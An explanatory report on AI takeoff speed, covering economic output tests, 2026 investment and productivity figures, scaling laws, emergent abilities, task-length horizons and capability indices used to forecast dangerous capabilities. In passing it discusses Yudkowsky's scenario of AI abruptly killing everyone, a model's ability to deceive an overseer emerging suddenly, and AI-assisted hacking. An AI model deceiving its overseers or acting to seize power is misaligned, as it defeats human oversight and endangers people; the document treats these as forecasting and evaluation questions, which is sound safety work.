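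Some output has no price. When an AI system improves its owner's research, nothing is sold, and there might be no payments when an AI builds machines for its own purposes. Christiano expects some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how they value AI research relative to other mental work. His most generous suggestion is to use the long-run value that alien accountants would assign to everything on Earth. He thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely on that measure, but human statisticians have no such measure.

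### Slow sectors

Suppose that producing anything requires every kind of task in fixed proportions, that AI does its share of the tasks at no cost, and that the people it replaces move to the remaining tasks. Output is then proportional to

1 ÷ (share of tasks that people still do)

Automating half of all tasks doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. Going from 98% to 99% doubles output, just as automating the first half of tasks did. Steady progress in the share of tasks that AI can do can therefore produce a very sudden rise in output as that share approaches 100%.

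Whether that counts as a fast takeoff depends on the pace of automation. If AI takes over another 10% of all tasks each year, output first doubles within a single year when the automated share goes from 80% to 90%. By then, output has already doubled over the four years in which the share went from 20% to 60%, so the takeoff is slow. If AI takes over 30% of all tasks each year, the first one-year doubling begins when the automated share is 40% and output is up by only two thirds, so the takeoff is fast. Leaving ordinary growth aside, the takeoff is fast only if full automation takes less than four years.

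Christiano thinks the need for human help makes a slow takeoff more likely, because people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI raises output well before it can fully replace anyone. A critic replied that this effect is negligible because, once AI works much faster than people, a person anywhere in the process delays everything else. Most of the gain would then come only when a company has removed the last person. Both effects seem real, and they might well apply to different industries, since a hospital will want human staff for longer than a software company will.

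Yudkowsky expects law and bureaucracy to limit output more than gaps in AI's abilities will. Flawless AI translation wouldn't remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay comes from regulation. Building more houses would raise output now, but it is illegal in many places, and he expects it to remain illegal when AI can do the building. In his main scenario, growth therefore stays at around 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. He thinks world output tends to stay on its trend, but an AI able to build its own advanced machinery could depart from that trend with nothing to push it back.

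If he is right, output would be the smoothest measure and the least useful as a warning. Until the last day, the output data would look the same as if AI were never going to matter much. Continued normal growth isn't much evidence for him either, because Christiano also expects AI to have a large effect on total output only fairly close to the end. Only a four-year doubling of output with people still in control would clearly separate the two views, and by then much of the time to act on the answer would have passed.

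### Investment, productivity and profits in 2026

The AI economy of late 2026 looks enormous or negligible depending on which figures one uses. The largest figures are for investment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the yearly capital spending of five large companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the companies' operating cash flow for the first time. He projects that the whole US buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took.

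The effect on GDP so far is much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 this spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because American companies import most of the equipment and imports don't add to US output. Adding the stock market boom that came with the buildout brings the effect to about 0.6%. Furman warns that these estimates come from only one model.

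Christiano's test uses world output, so the imports do count, because a server made abroad adds to another country's GDP. But the United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so the extra spending comes to about a third of 1% of the world total. That increase built up over more than two years, which is far below growth of 19% a year.

Nearly all of this is demand, meaning money spent because people expect AI to be valuable. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later finds a use for it. The claim that AI will transform the economy is about supply, or how much people can produce with AI's help. Furman leaves productivity gains out of his estimate and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

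Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI appears to have had only a small effect on total productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. US labour productivity has been growing by roughly 2.5% a year. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, this growth no longer looks like a technology boom once it is adjusted for working hours and how intensively businesses use their capacity.

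Individual workers report much larger effects. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity and half said it helped them make better decisions, but only 37% of organisations reported any positive contribution to operating profit, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*. The survey report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

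These profit figures can mislead in either direction. When competitors all adopt the same tool, they may pass the savings on to customers, so output rises while profits don't. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, or spend that time on things that don't raise output. The 37% also counts an organisation whose profits rose by 0.1% the same as one whose profits doubled.

Share prices respond sooner than any of these. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Kokotajlo considers AI companies' shares a significantly better measure than world output, though still not a great one. A share price can rise years before the product has any effect, but it also rises when investors are wrong.

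### Revenue as an earlier test

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI now, and it can grow enormously before world output changes. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, although most businesses use AI lightly or not at all. Gross output counts a company's sales before subtracting what it buys from others. AI laboratories buy much of their computing from cloud companies, so the same customer's dollar can count toward the sales of both the laboratory and the cloud company.

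Cloud companies' growth is another rough indicator. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) gives first-quarter growth of 63% for Google Cloud and 28% for Amazon's cloud business. Both figures are well short of the threefold annual growth at which the conclusion of Christiano's simple model changes. But they also include ordinary storage and computing, so they don't show how fast the AI part is growing.

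Christiano has proposed using revenue as evidence about takeoff speed long before the output test can give a result. He says that on the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, the figure could be much lower. He represented it with a range from $10 million to $10 trillion, giving equal probability to each of the six factors of ten. He guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023, which is two factors of ten above the bottom of the range. The probability of reaching that level before explosive growth was two thirds on the fast view and practically certain on the slow view, so reaching it should shift the odds by a factor of 3/2 towards a slow takeoff. At $100 billion the factor would be 3.

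A critic replied that the fast view makes no such prediction. On that view, today's language models are a different kind of system from the AI that will eventually take off, so a theory about that AI need not predict language models' sales, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly a radioactive isotope decays. The critic added that it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn more than $1 billion a year, because translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed implies that existing systems won't transform the world first. He argued that anyone who makes such a claim has to expect revenue from existing systems to level off somewhere, and should be willing to say where.

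The critic seems right about the first few billion dollars of revenue, which hardly anyone would have ruled out. But Christiano is right that this objection becomes less plausible as revenue rises, and at $10 trillion it would be hard to maintain that the important kind of AI had yet to appear. Most of the useful evidence from this test would therefore come at levels of revenue that nobody has reached. Starting from $1 billion in 2023, revenue would pass $10 trillion in 2032 if it tripled every year, or in 2037 if it doubled every year. If superintelligence arrives before then, the test will end early and both sides will be able to claim that the result supports them.

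Another problem with revenue, Christiano notes, is that it depends on whether a transaction happens between two companies or inside one. He adds that cost might be a more robust measure if large technology companies use most of their AI's output in their own work. A laboratory that used its best system only to build the next one would have high costs and rapid progress but no revenue from that system.

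### Powerful AI in a little-changed economy

By late 2026 AI systems have very advanced abilities in programming and mathematics, while productivity statistics have barely moved. Christiano had argued that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. In a comment thread of the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, one participant argued that the world is clearly not transformed in that sense, so anyone who thinks that takeoff has begun, or that superintelligence is only a few years away, is describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The participant believed neither of those things.

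Short timelines make a takeoff more likely to count as fast on this test, even if every system is only slightly better than the last. If world output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. Someone who expects superintelligence, and output doubling within a year, by the start of 2029 must therefore expect either extraordinary growth almost at once or a fast takeoff.

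Another participant in the thread thought takeoff had not started. On this view, output has shown neither kind of doubling and no discernible effect of AI, so there has been little chance to learn whether takeoff will be slow. A third thought takeoff had started, but under conditions missing from earlier models. Researchers used to picture takeoff as the period between AGI and superintelligence, but the systems that came first are not AGI. They are better than most people at some things and worse at others, and they already speed up programming and mathematics.

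These replies conflict less than they seem to, because the first dates the start of takeoff by its impact and the second by capability. Evidence that AI has little economic effect counts against a slow takeoff with economic consequences but not against one without them, a point made in the discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, an essay by Eli Dourado. Such evidence is therefore not by itself a reason to expect a discontinuity, though people often treat it as one. If the economy hardly changes, capability may be about to jump, but it may equally be rising steadily while regulation, old habits and unfinished factories keep its effects out of the statistics.

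Kokotajlo's estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff depended on how the term was defined. He put it at 70% in the intuitive sense, and at about 85% if fast takeoff was defined by the doubling times of world output.

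## From compute and training loss to success at tasks

The smoothest curve in AI relates a language model's training loss to the computing power used to train it. A model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a loss of zero.

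### What a scaling law says

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of compute:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^0.05

*C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and this pattern held over a more than millionfold range of compute. The formula assumes that developers divide their compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla used the same compute as its predecessor Gopher, but had a quarter as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on four times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

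The usual formula now treats the two separately:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the first published estimates of the constants. They put *E* at 1.82, *A* at 482, α at 0.348, *B* at 2,085 and β at 0.366. With these values the formula gives the following losses, the larger ones by extrapolation:

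| Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 | 2.17 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 1.97 | 14% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 10,000 | 1.89 | 15% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.82 | 16% |

Ten thousand times more compute raises the typical probability from 11% to 15%. These numbers don't show whether any of the models can do algebra or write a working program.

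The curve is also smooth only for well-tuned models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with many settings, such as how fast the model learns. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. This fits the argument that people make smooth progress in what they optimise, since training is designed to reduce loss.

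### Abilities that seemed to appear at scale

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when its loss on a particular task does not. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model might write. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing these digits to getting them all right. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to zero, but this improvement lowers its average loss by only 0.00002.

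Their examples come from GPT-3 and Gopher, two large models of the time. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full 280-billion version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

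*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. One case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM then beat chance with about eight times the compute and no major change of design, so the lack of improvement across GPT-3's many sizes had been poor evidence about how a larger model would do.

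These graphs don't show a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because their horizontal axis is model scale, not date. They also have large gaps between data points. GPT-3's two largest versions differ more than thirteenfold in size, so a steady improvement between them would look like a jump if nobody tested a model of intermediate size.

### A task of a hundred steps

Scoring can also make steady improvement look sudden, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued. Testers usually count a sum as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For a 100-step task, raising reliability per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from 0.6% to 37%, and raising reliability to 99.9% brings the success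 rate to 90%.

Success on the 100-step task rises steeply but continuously. To go from 10% to 90% success, a model has to cut its error rate per step about 22-fold, which would take about four and a half years if the error rate halved every year. The factor is almost the same for a task of 1,000 steps, so longer tasks become possible later but not much more abruptly. The rise looks sudden because it follows a long period in which any ordinary test would record a success rate of zero. At 90% reliability per step, for example, the model completes the 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts.

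Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on two arithmetic tasks with the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sudden gains became smooth. When they kept the strict score but set many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities depended on one of two all-or-nothing scores. For one family of Google models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also produced an "emergent" ability in simple image networks by counting an image as reproduced only if the error was below a cutoff.

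Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. In six tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers improved while the usual scores were still close to chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because sudden gains also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a series of correct steps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right answer from 10% to 24% if another option is still more probable. They claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities came from the choice of score, not that such abilities are impossible.

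The assumption of independent mistakes is also false, as they acknowledge, which matters for long tasks. Suppose a model with 95% reliability per step learns to catch and repair nine in ten of its own mistakes. Its effective reliability per step rises to 99.5%, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 61%. Its reliability on the first attempt at each step stays at 95%, so someone who tracked only that would see no change.

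### When only complete success counts

A graded score can be smooth and still measure the wrong thing. A company that wants software to run its payroll gets little from a program that is 95% correct, and an attacker who gets most of the way into a network has not stolen anything. The rate of complete success is close to what both care about, and steady gains in reliability per step matter to them mainly because they raise that rate.

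People also need different success rates. At 95% reliability per step, an attacker who can try the 100-step task 200 times without anyone noticing has about a 70% chance of completing it at least once. An operator who gets a single attempt and must not fail may need more than 99.9% reliability per step. The same smooth improvement in the model therefore matters to the attacker long before it matters to the operator.

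The graded score gives forecasters better warning, provided someone knows roughly how many steps the dangerous task requires. A rise in that score from 95% to 99% would be alarming for a 100-step attack but unremarkable for a three-step task. The all-or-nothing score is the better guide to what the model can already do. A laboratory that publishes only the all-or-nothing score will give readers little warning, while one that publishes only the graded score will leave them unsure how much has changed.

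### Abrupt gains on graded scores

Changing how a test is scored does not remove every sudden gain. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models 12 tests and plotted the results against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

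On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams by the probability the models gave to the right answer and by the Brier score, and the turning point remained under both measures.

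However, once the loss fell below 2.2, scores began to climb gradually rather than jumping to a high level. A laboratory that tested its models often would therefore see the first weak results well before strong ones. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so nobody can use it to infer the abilities of another company's model from that model's loss.

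Chance in training can also produce abrupt differences in success. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that largely failed, and the two groups were still visible on a score based on loss. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even though the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. The one real threshold was at three layers, where successful runs suddenly appeared.

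The researchers found the same split in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with some exam questions. In some runs it never learned the multiple-choice format and scored close to zero, while in others it did at least as well as guessing. A version three times as large learned the format every time.

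Whether progress looks smooth can therefore depend on how many models you look at. Suppose the chance that a training run produces some skill is 10% in one generation of models, 40% in the next and 80% in the one after. If a hundred developers each train a model in every generation, the share of models with the skill rises steadily. A single developer that trains one model per generation sees the skill go from absent to present in one step, and doesn't know beforehand which generation that will be. Frontier AI is closer to the single-developer case, because so few companies can afford the largest runs.

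Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when models learn a task within a single training run. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and examined ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model is given a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence again without its last number, which it has to supply. The probability it gives to the right number stays very low, then rises sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varies randomly between runs. Larger models learn the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learn it.

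The jump here coincides with a change in the model's attention, the part that selects which earlier tokens to use. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. Scoring can't explain the jump, because the score was already a graded probability and the model itself had changed.

However, these skills are very simple, and the models are far smaller than any now on sale. A complex ability such as deceiving an overseer would presumably draw on many such skills. If they arrive at random times and each one helps a little, the complex ability improves smoothly, but if all of them are necessary, it appears only when the last one does. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that a model could then move from one risk class to another before anyone had prepared for it.

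### Predicting test scores from compute

If task scores rose smoothly and predictably with scale, a developer could forecast them from small models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Only some of the other 28 showed a sudden breakthrough. The rest got worse with scale, went up and down, were very noisy or had no trend. The result is better evidence that scores are hard to predict than that they jump.

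Scores on the same set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a smooth trend in another's. Among other differences, the two groups used different numbers of answer choices. So whether progress on that test counts as smooth depends partly on how the questions are formatted.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted accuracy on 12 tests directly from compute, without using loss. If *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, their formula is

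−log *Q* = *A* ÷ *C*^α

This has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for a task of many steps, in which *A* would grow with the number of steps. It also implies a wide transition. Raising *Q* from 10% to 90% means reducing −log *Q* about 22-fold, which would take nearly 500 times more compute if α were 0.5. If compute grew fivefold per year, this would take almost four years.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average, and by five to six on the school mathematics problems. The researchers excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores are noisy. The formula can therefore predict how fast a score will rise once it has clearly begun to rise, but they did not test whether anyone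 can predict when the rise will begin, which is the main point in dispute over emergence.

Longer extrapolations have sometimes worked. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute. The average improved smoothly, but models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew. The average is therefore a safer guide to a model's general programming ability than to whether it can write a particular piece of malicious code.

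### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's model of takeoff maps effective compute directly to the share of cognitive tasks AI could perform, without using loss or test scores. Effective compute rises eightfold if a developer uses four times as many operations and its new algorithms need only half as many for the same result.

He estimates that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. Given his 10,000-fold gap, training AI to do 20% of those tasks would take about 10³². He interpolates between these points, so each increase in effective compute lets AI do some more tasks.

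How long the transition takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. A 10,000-fold increase takes almost six years if effective compute grows by a factor of five a year, three years at a factor of 22, and two years at a factor of 100. Davidson expects growth of more than fivefold a year and thinks 100-fold is possible. He expects investors to spend more once AI is clearly valuable, and AI to do a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. In his simulations, this automation of research shortens the transition by a factor of about 2.5. His median estimate for the transition is three years, with a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

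Because the model assumes continuity, its simulations show only how fast takeoff happens. Whatever numbers one enters, AI passes through every level of automation between 20% and 100%. Someone who expects a new kind of AI to make existing compute far more powerful overnight disagrees with that assumption, and running the simulations can't settle the disagreement.

The result depends much more on the size of the gap than on the assumption of smoothness. Davidson considers gaps from tenfold to a billionfold. One argument for a small gap is that human brains are only three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he calculates that a model three times as large would need only about ten times the training compute. If a tenfold gap were enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, the transition would take between six and seventeen months at the growth rates he expects. An argument for a large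 gap is that AI has large advantages over people on some tasks, such as those that depend on memory, and few on others, so it might do the first 20% long before the rest. His estimate of a 10,000-fold gap is a compromise between these arguments, and there is little evidence for it.

The assumption of smoothness is more plausible than the dispute over emergent abilities might suggest, because it concerns the share of a very large number of tasks that AI can do. Suppose AI goes from useless to perfect at each task at a single level of effective compute, and these levels are spread evenly over the 10,000-fold range. Each doubling of effective compute then adds about six percentage points to the share, which rises steadily even though ability at each task jumps. Scores that combine many tests are often smooth for a similar reason.

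The share would rise suddenly if many of those levels lay close together. Du and colleagues found a small cluster of four tests that began to improve at about the same loss. But two of the four were general-knowledge exams and the other two were the same mathematics problems in different languages, so they may have depended on the same few skills. It is much harder to tell whether legal research and logistics depend on common skills to the same degree, and Davidson's model does not cover this.

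### How far smooth inputs support the claim of 2018

If capability meant training loss, the scaling laws would come close to proving Christiano's first premise, that a slightly less capable AI comes before an extremely capable one, as long as nobody increased compute enormously in one go. A developer that used 100 times more compute than anyone before could predict its model's loss, but no finished model would exist with a loss between the new model's and the previous best. Only unfinished versions from the developer's own training run would pass through that range, and outsiders would not see them.

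Smooth loss also gives some support to the idea that no developer will get far ahead. If models with the same loss have the same abilities, a rival that is slightly behind in loss will usually be slightly behind in what its models can do. But this rule holds only for models trained on the same data, and competing companies use different data. Developers also train their models further after initial training, for example to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can substantially change test performance without any change in the compute used for initial training. Two companies could therefore have nearly identical loss curves and sell products of very different quality.

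Loss is least informative about Christiano's second premise, that the slightly less capable AI would already have almost as much effect on the world. A developer can use a scaling law to predict when its next model will reach a loss of 2.2, but it will know that exam scores start to rise at that loss only if it has seen this happen before. Nobody has yet seen the loss at which an ability appears if no model has that ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that predicting a hazardous ability requires knowing how and when such transitions occur, and that scaling laws from smaller models offer limited help.

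A developer can still use smooth inputs such as compute to decide when to test. Suppose it tests for a dangerous ability after every doubling of compute. If the ability takes a 500-fold increase in compute to go from 10% to 90% success, the developer will run about nine tests during that rise. But an ability that appears between two neighbouring copies of the same model could be missing from one test and fully present in the next, even though the loss has hardly changed.

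## How composite scores can call the same AI model a jump or on trend

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged the model too good at hacking to release to the public. Epoch AI later placed it about seven months ahead of trend in one hacking skill, but the blogger thezvi saw no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size. Both verdicts depend on how someone combined many test results into one scale and on what they took the earlier trend to be, so a curve of compute or training loss could not have settled the disagreement.

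### Task length as a yardstick

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

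To find the human times, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

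The horizon averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

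Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 5.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. The horizon therefore roughly doubled between two models released about two months apart. At the post-2023 rate, doubling takes a little over four months, so Opus 4.6 was perhaps two months early. An early version of Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, the point above which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

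The growth trend is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not change the growth rate, but at the recent pace it would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months.

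### How a horizon becomes infinite

A horizon can shoot up while ability improves by the same amount each year. Suppose a model makes errors at a constant rate, and any error it fails to correct ruins the task. Its 50% horizon is then 0.69 divided by the number of uncorrected errors per hour of human work. If that number falls by 0.1 a year, the horizon grows as follows:

| Year | Uncorrected errors per hour | 50% time horizon |
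|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 hours |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours |
| 5 | 0 | No limit |

The last improvement is no larger than the others. But an analyst who saw the horizon double in year 4 and expected it to double again would predict 14 hours for year 5. The year 5 result is infinitely many years ahead of that exponential trend, but exactly on the straight-line trend in errors.

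A model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to half, can be infinite even if the model still makes mistakes. This would be true of a system that can do every task a human can and succeeds more than half the time however long the task. If anyone builds such a system, horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. A forecaster who only extends the exponential never reaches human level, so they have to pick a finite length, such as a working career, to stand in for it.

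If errors instead halved every year without reaching zero, the horizon would keep doubling and stay finite. METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to early 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That is decent evidence about those years, but a curve with a distant upturn can look exponential for a long time beforehand.

An apparent upturn can also come from a shortage of hard tasks. AISI calculates similar horizons for hacking, at 80% reliability, and its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks longer than eight hours, so the data don't show the task length at which it begins to fail. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

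Before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived, AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. A model two doublings above the previous record would represent 16 months of progress at the older rate but about nine at the newer one. The two models beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

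Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon rose from about 2 minutes to 30 in one step would gain almost four doublings, or nearly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace, from a small improvement in ability.

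### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times altogether. It borrows a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, all estimated together from the scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The same model can therefore look like a modest advance on one benchmark and a large one on the other, even when both scores imply the same capability.

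Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. They came out about fourteen months apart. At that pace, the four-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is a little under three months of progress. The estimates don't use release dates, so a straight-line trend in the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

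*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. For example, any success at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and a higher success rate would add comparatively little. Epoch AI's formula does produce distances between models, but they depend on the assumed shape of the curve and on which benchmarks exist. These distances are good enough for comparing a model's advance with earlier advances on the same tests, which is all a trend requires, though they don't show how much more a model can do in the world.

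A single number also hides differences between skills. When GPT-6 Astra topped the overall index, Lee reported that it scored 170 on a version limited to mathematics but only 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The problem is worse when the index scores people as well as models. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ordering can reproduce both results, so *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skill scales. An index that shows a model passing "human level" may be averaging a skill in which the model passed people years ago with one in which it still trails them.

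The index also needs tests that models haven't already solved. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, lie between 10% and 90%. A model that had solved every benchmark would therefore have no score, much as it would have no finite time horizon.

### Seven months ahead

For hacking, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend models had followed since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

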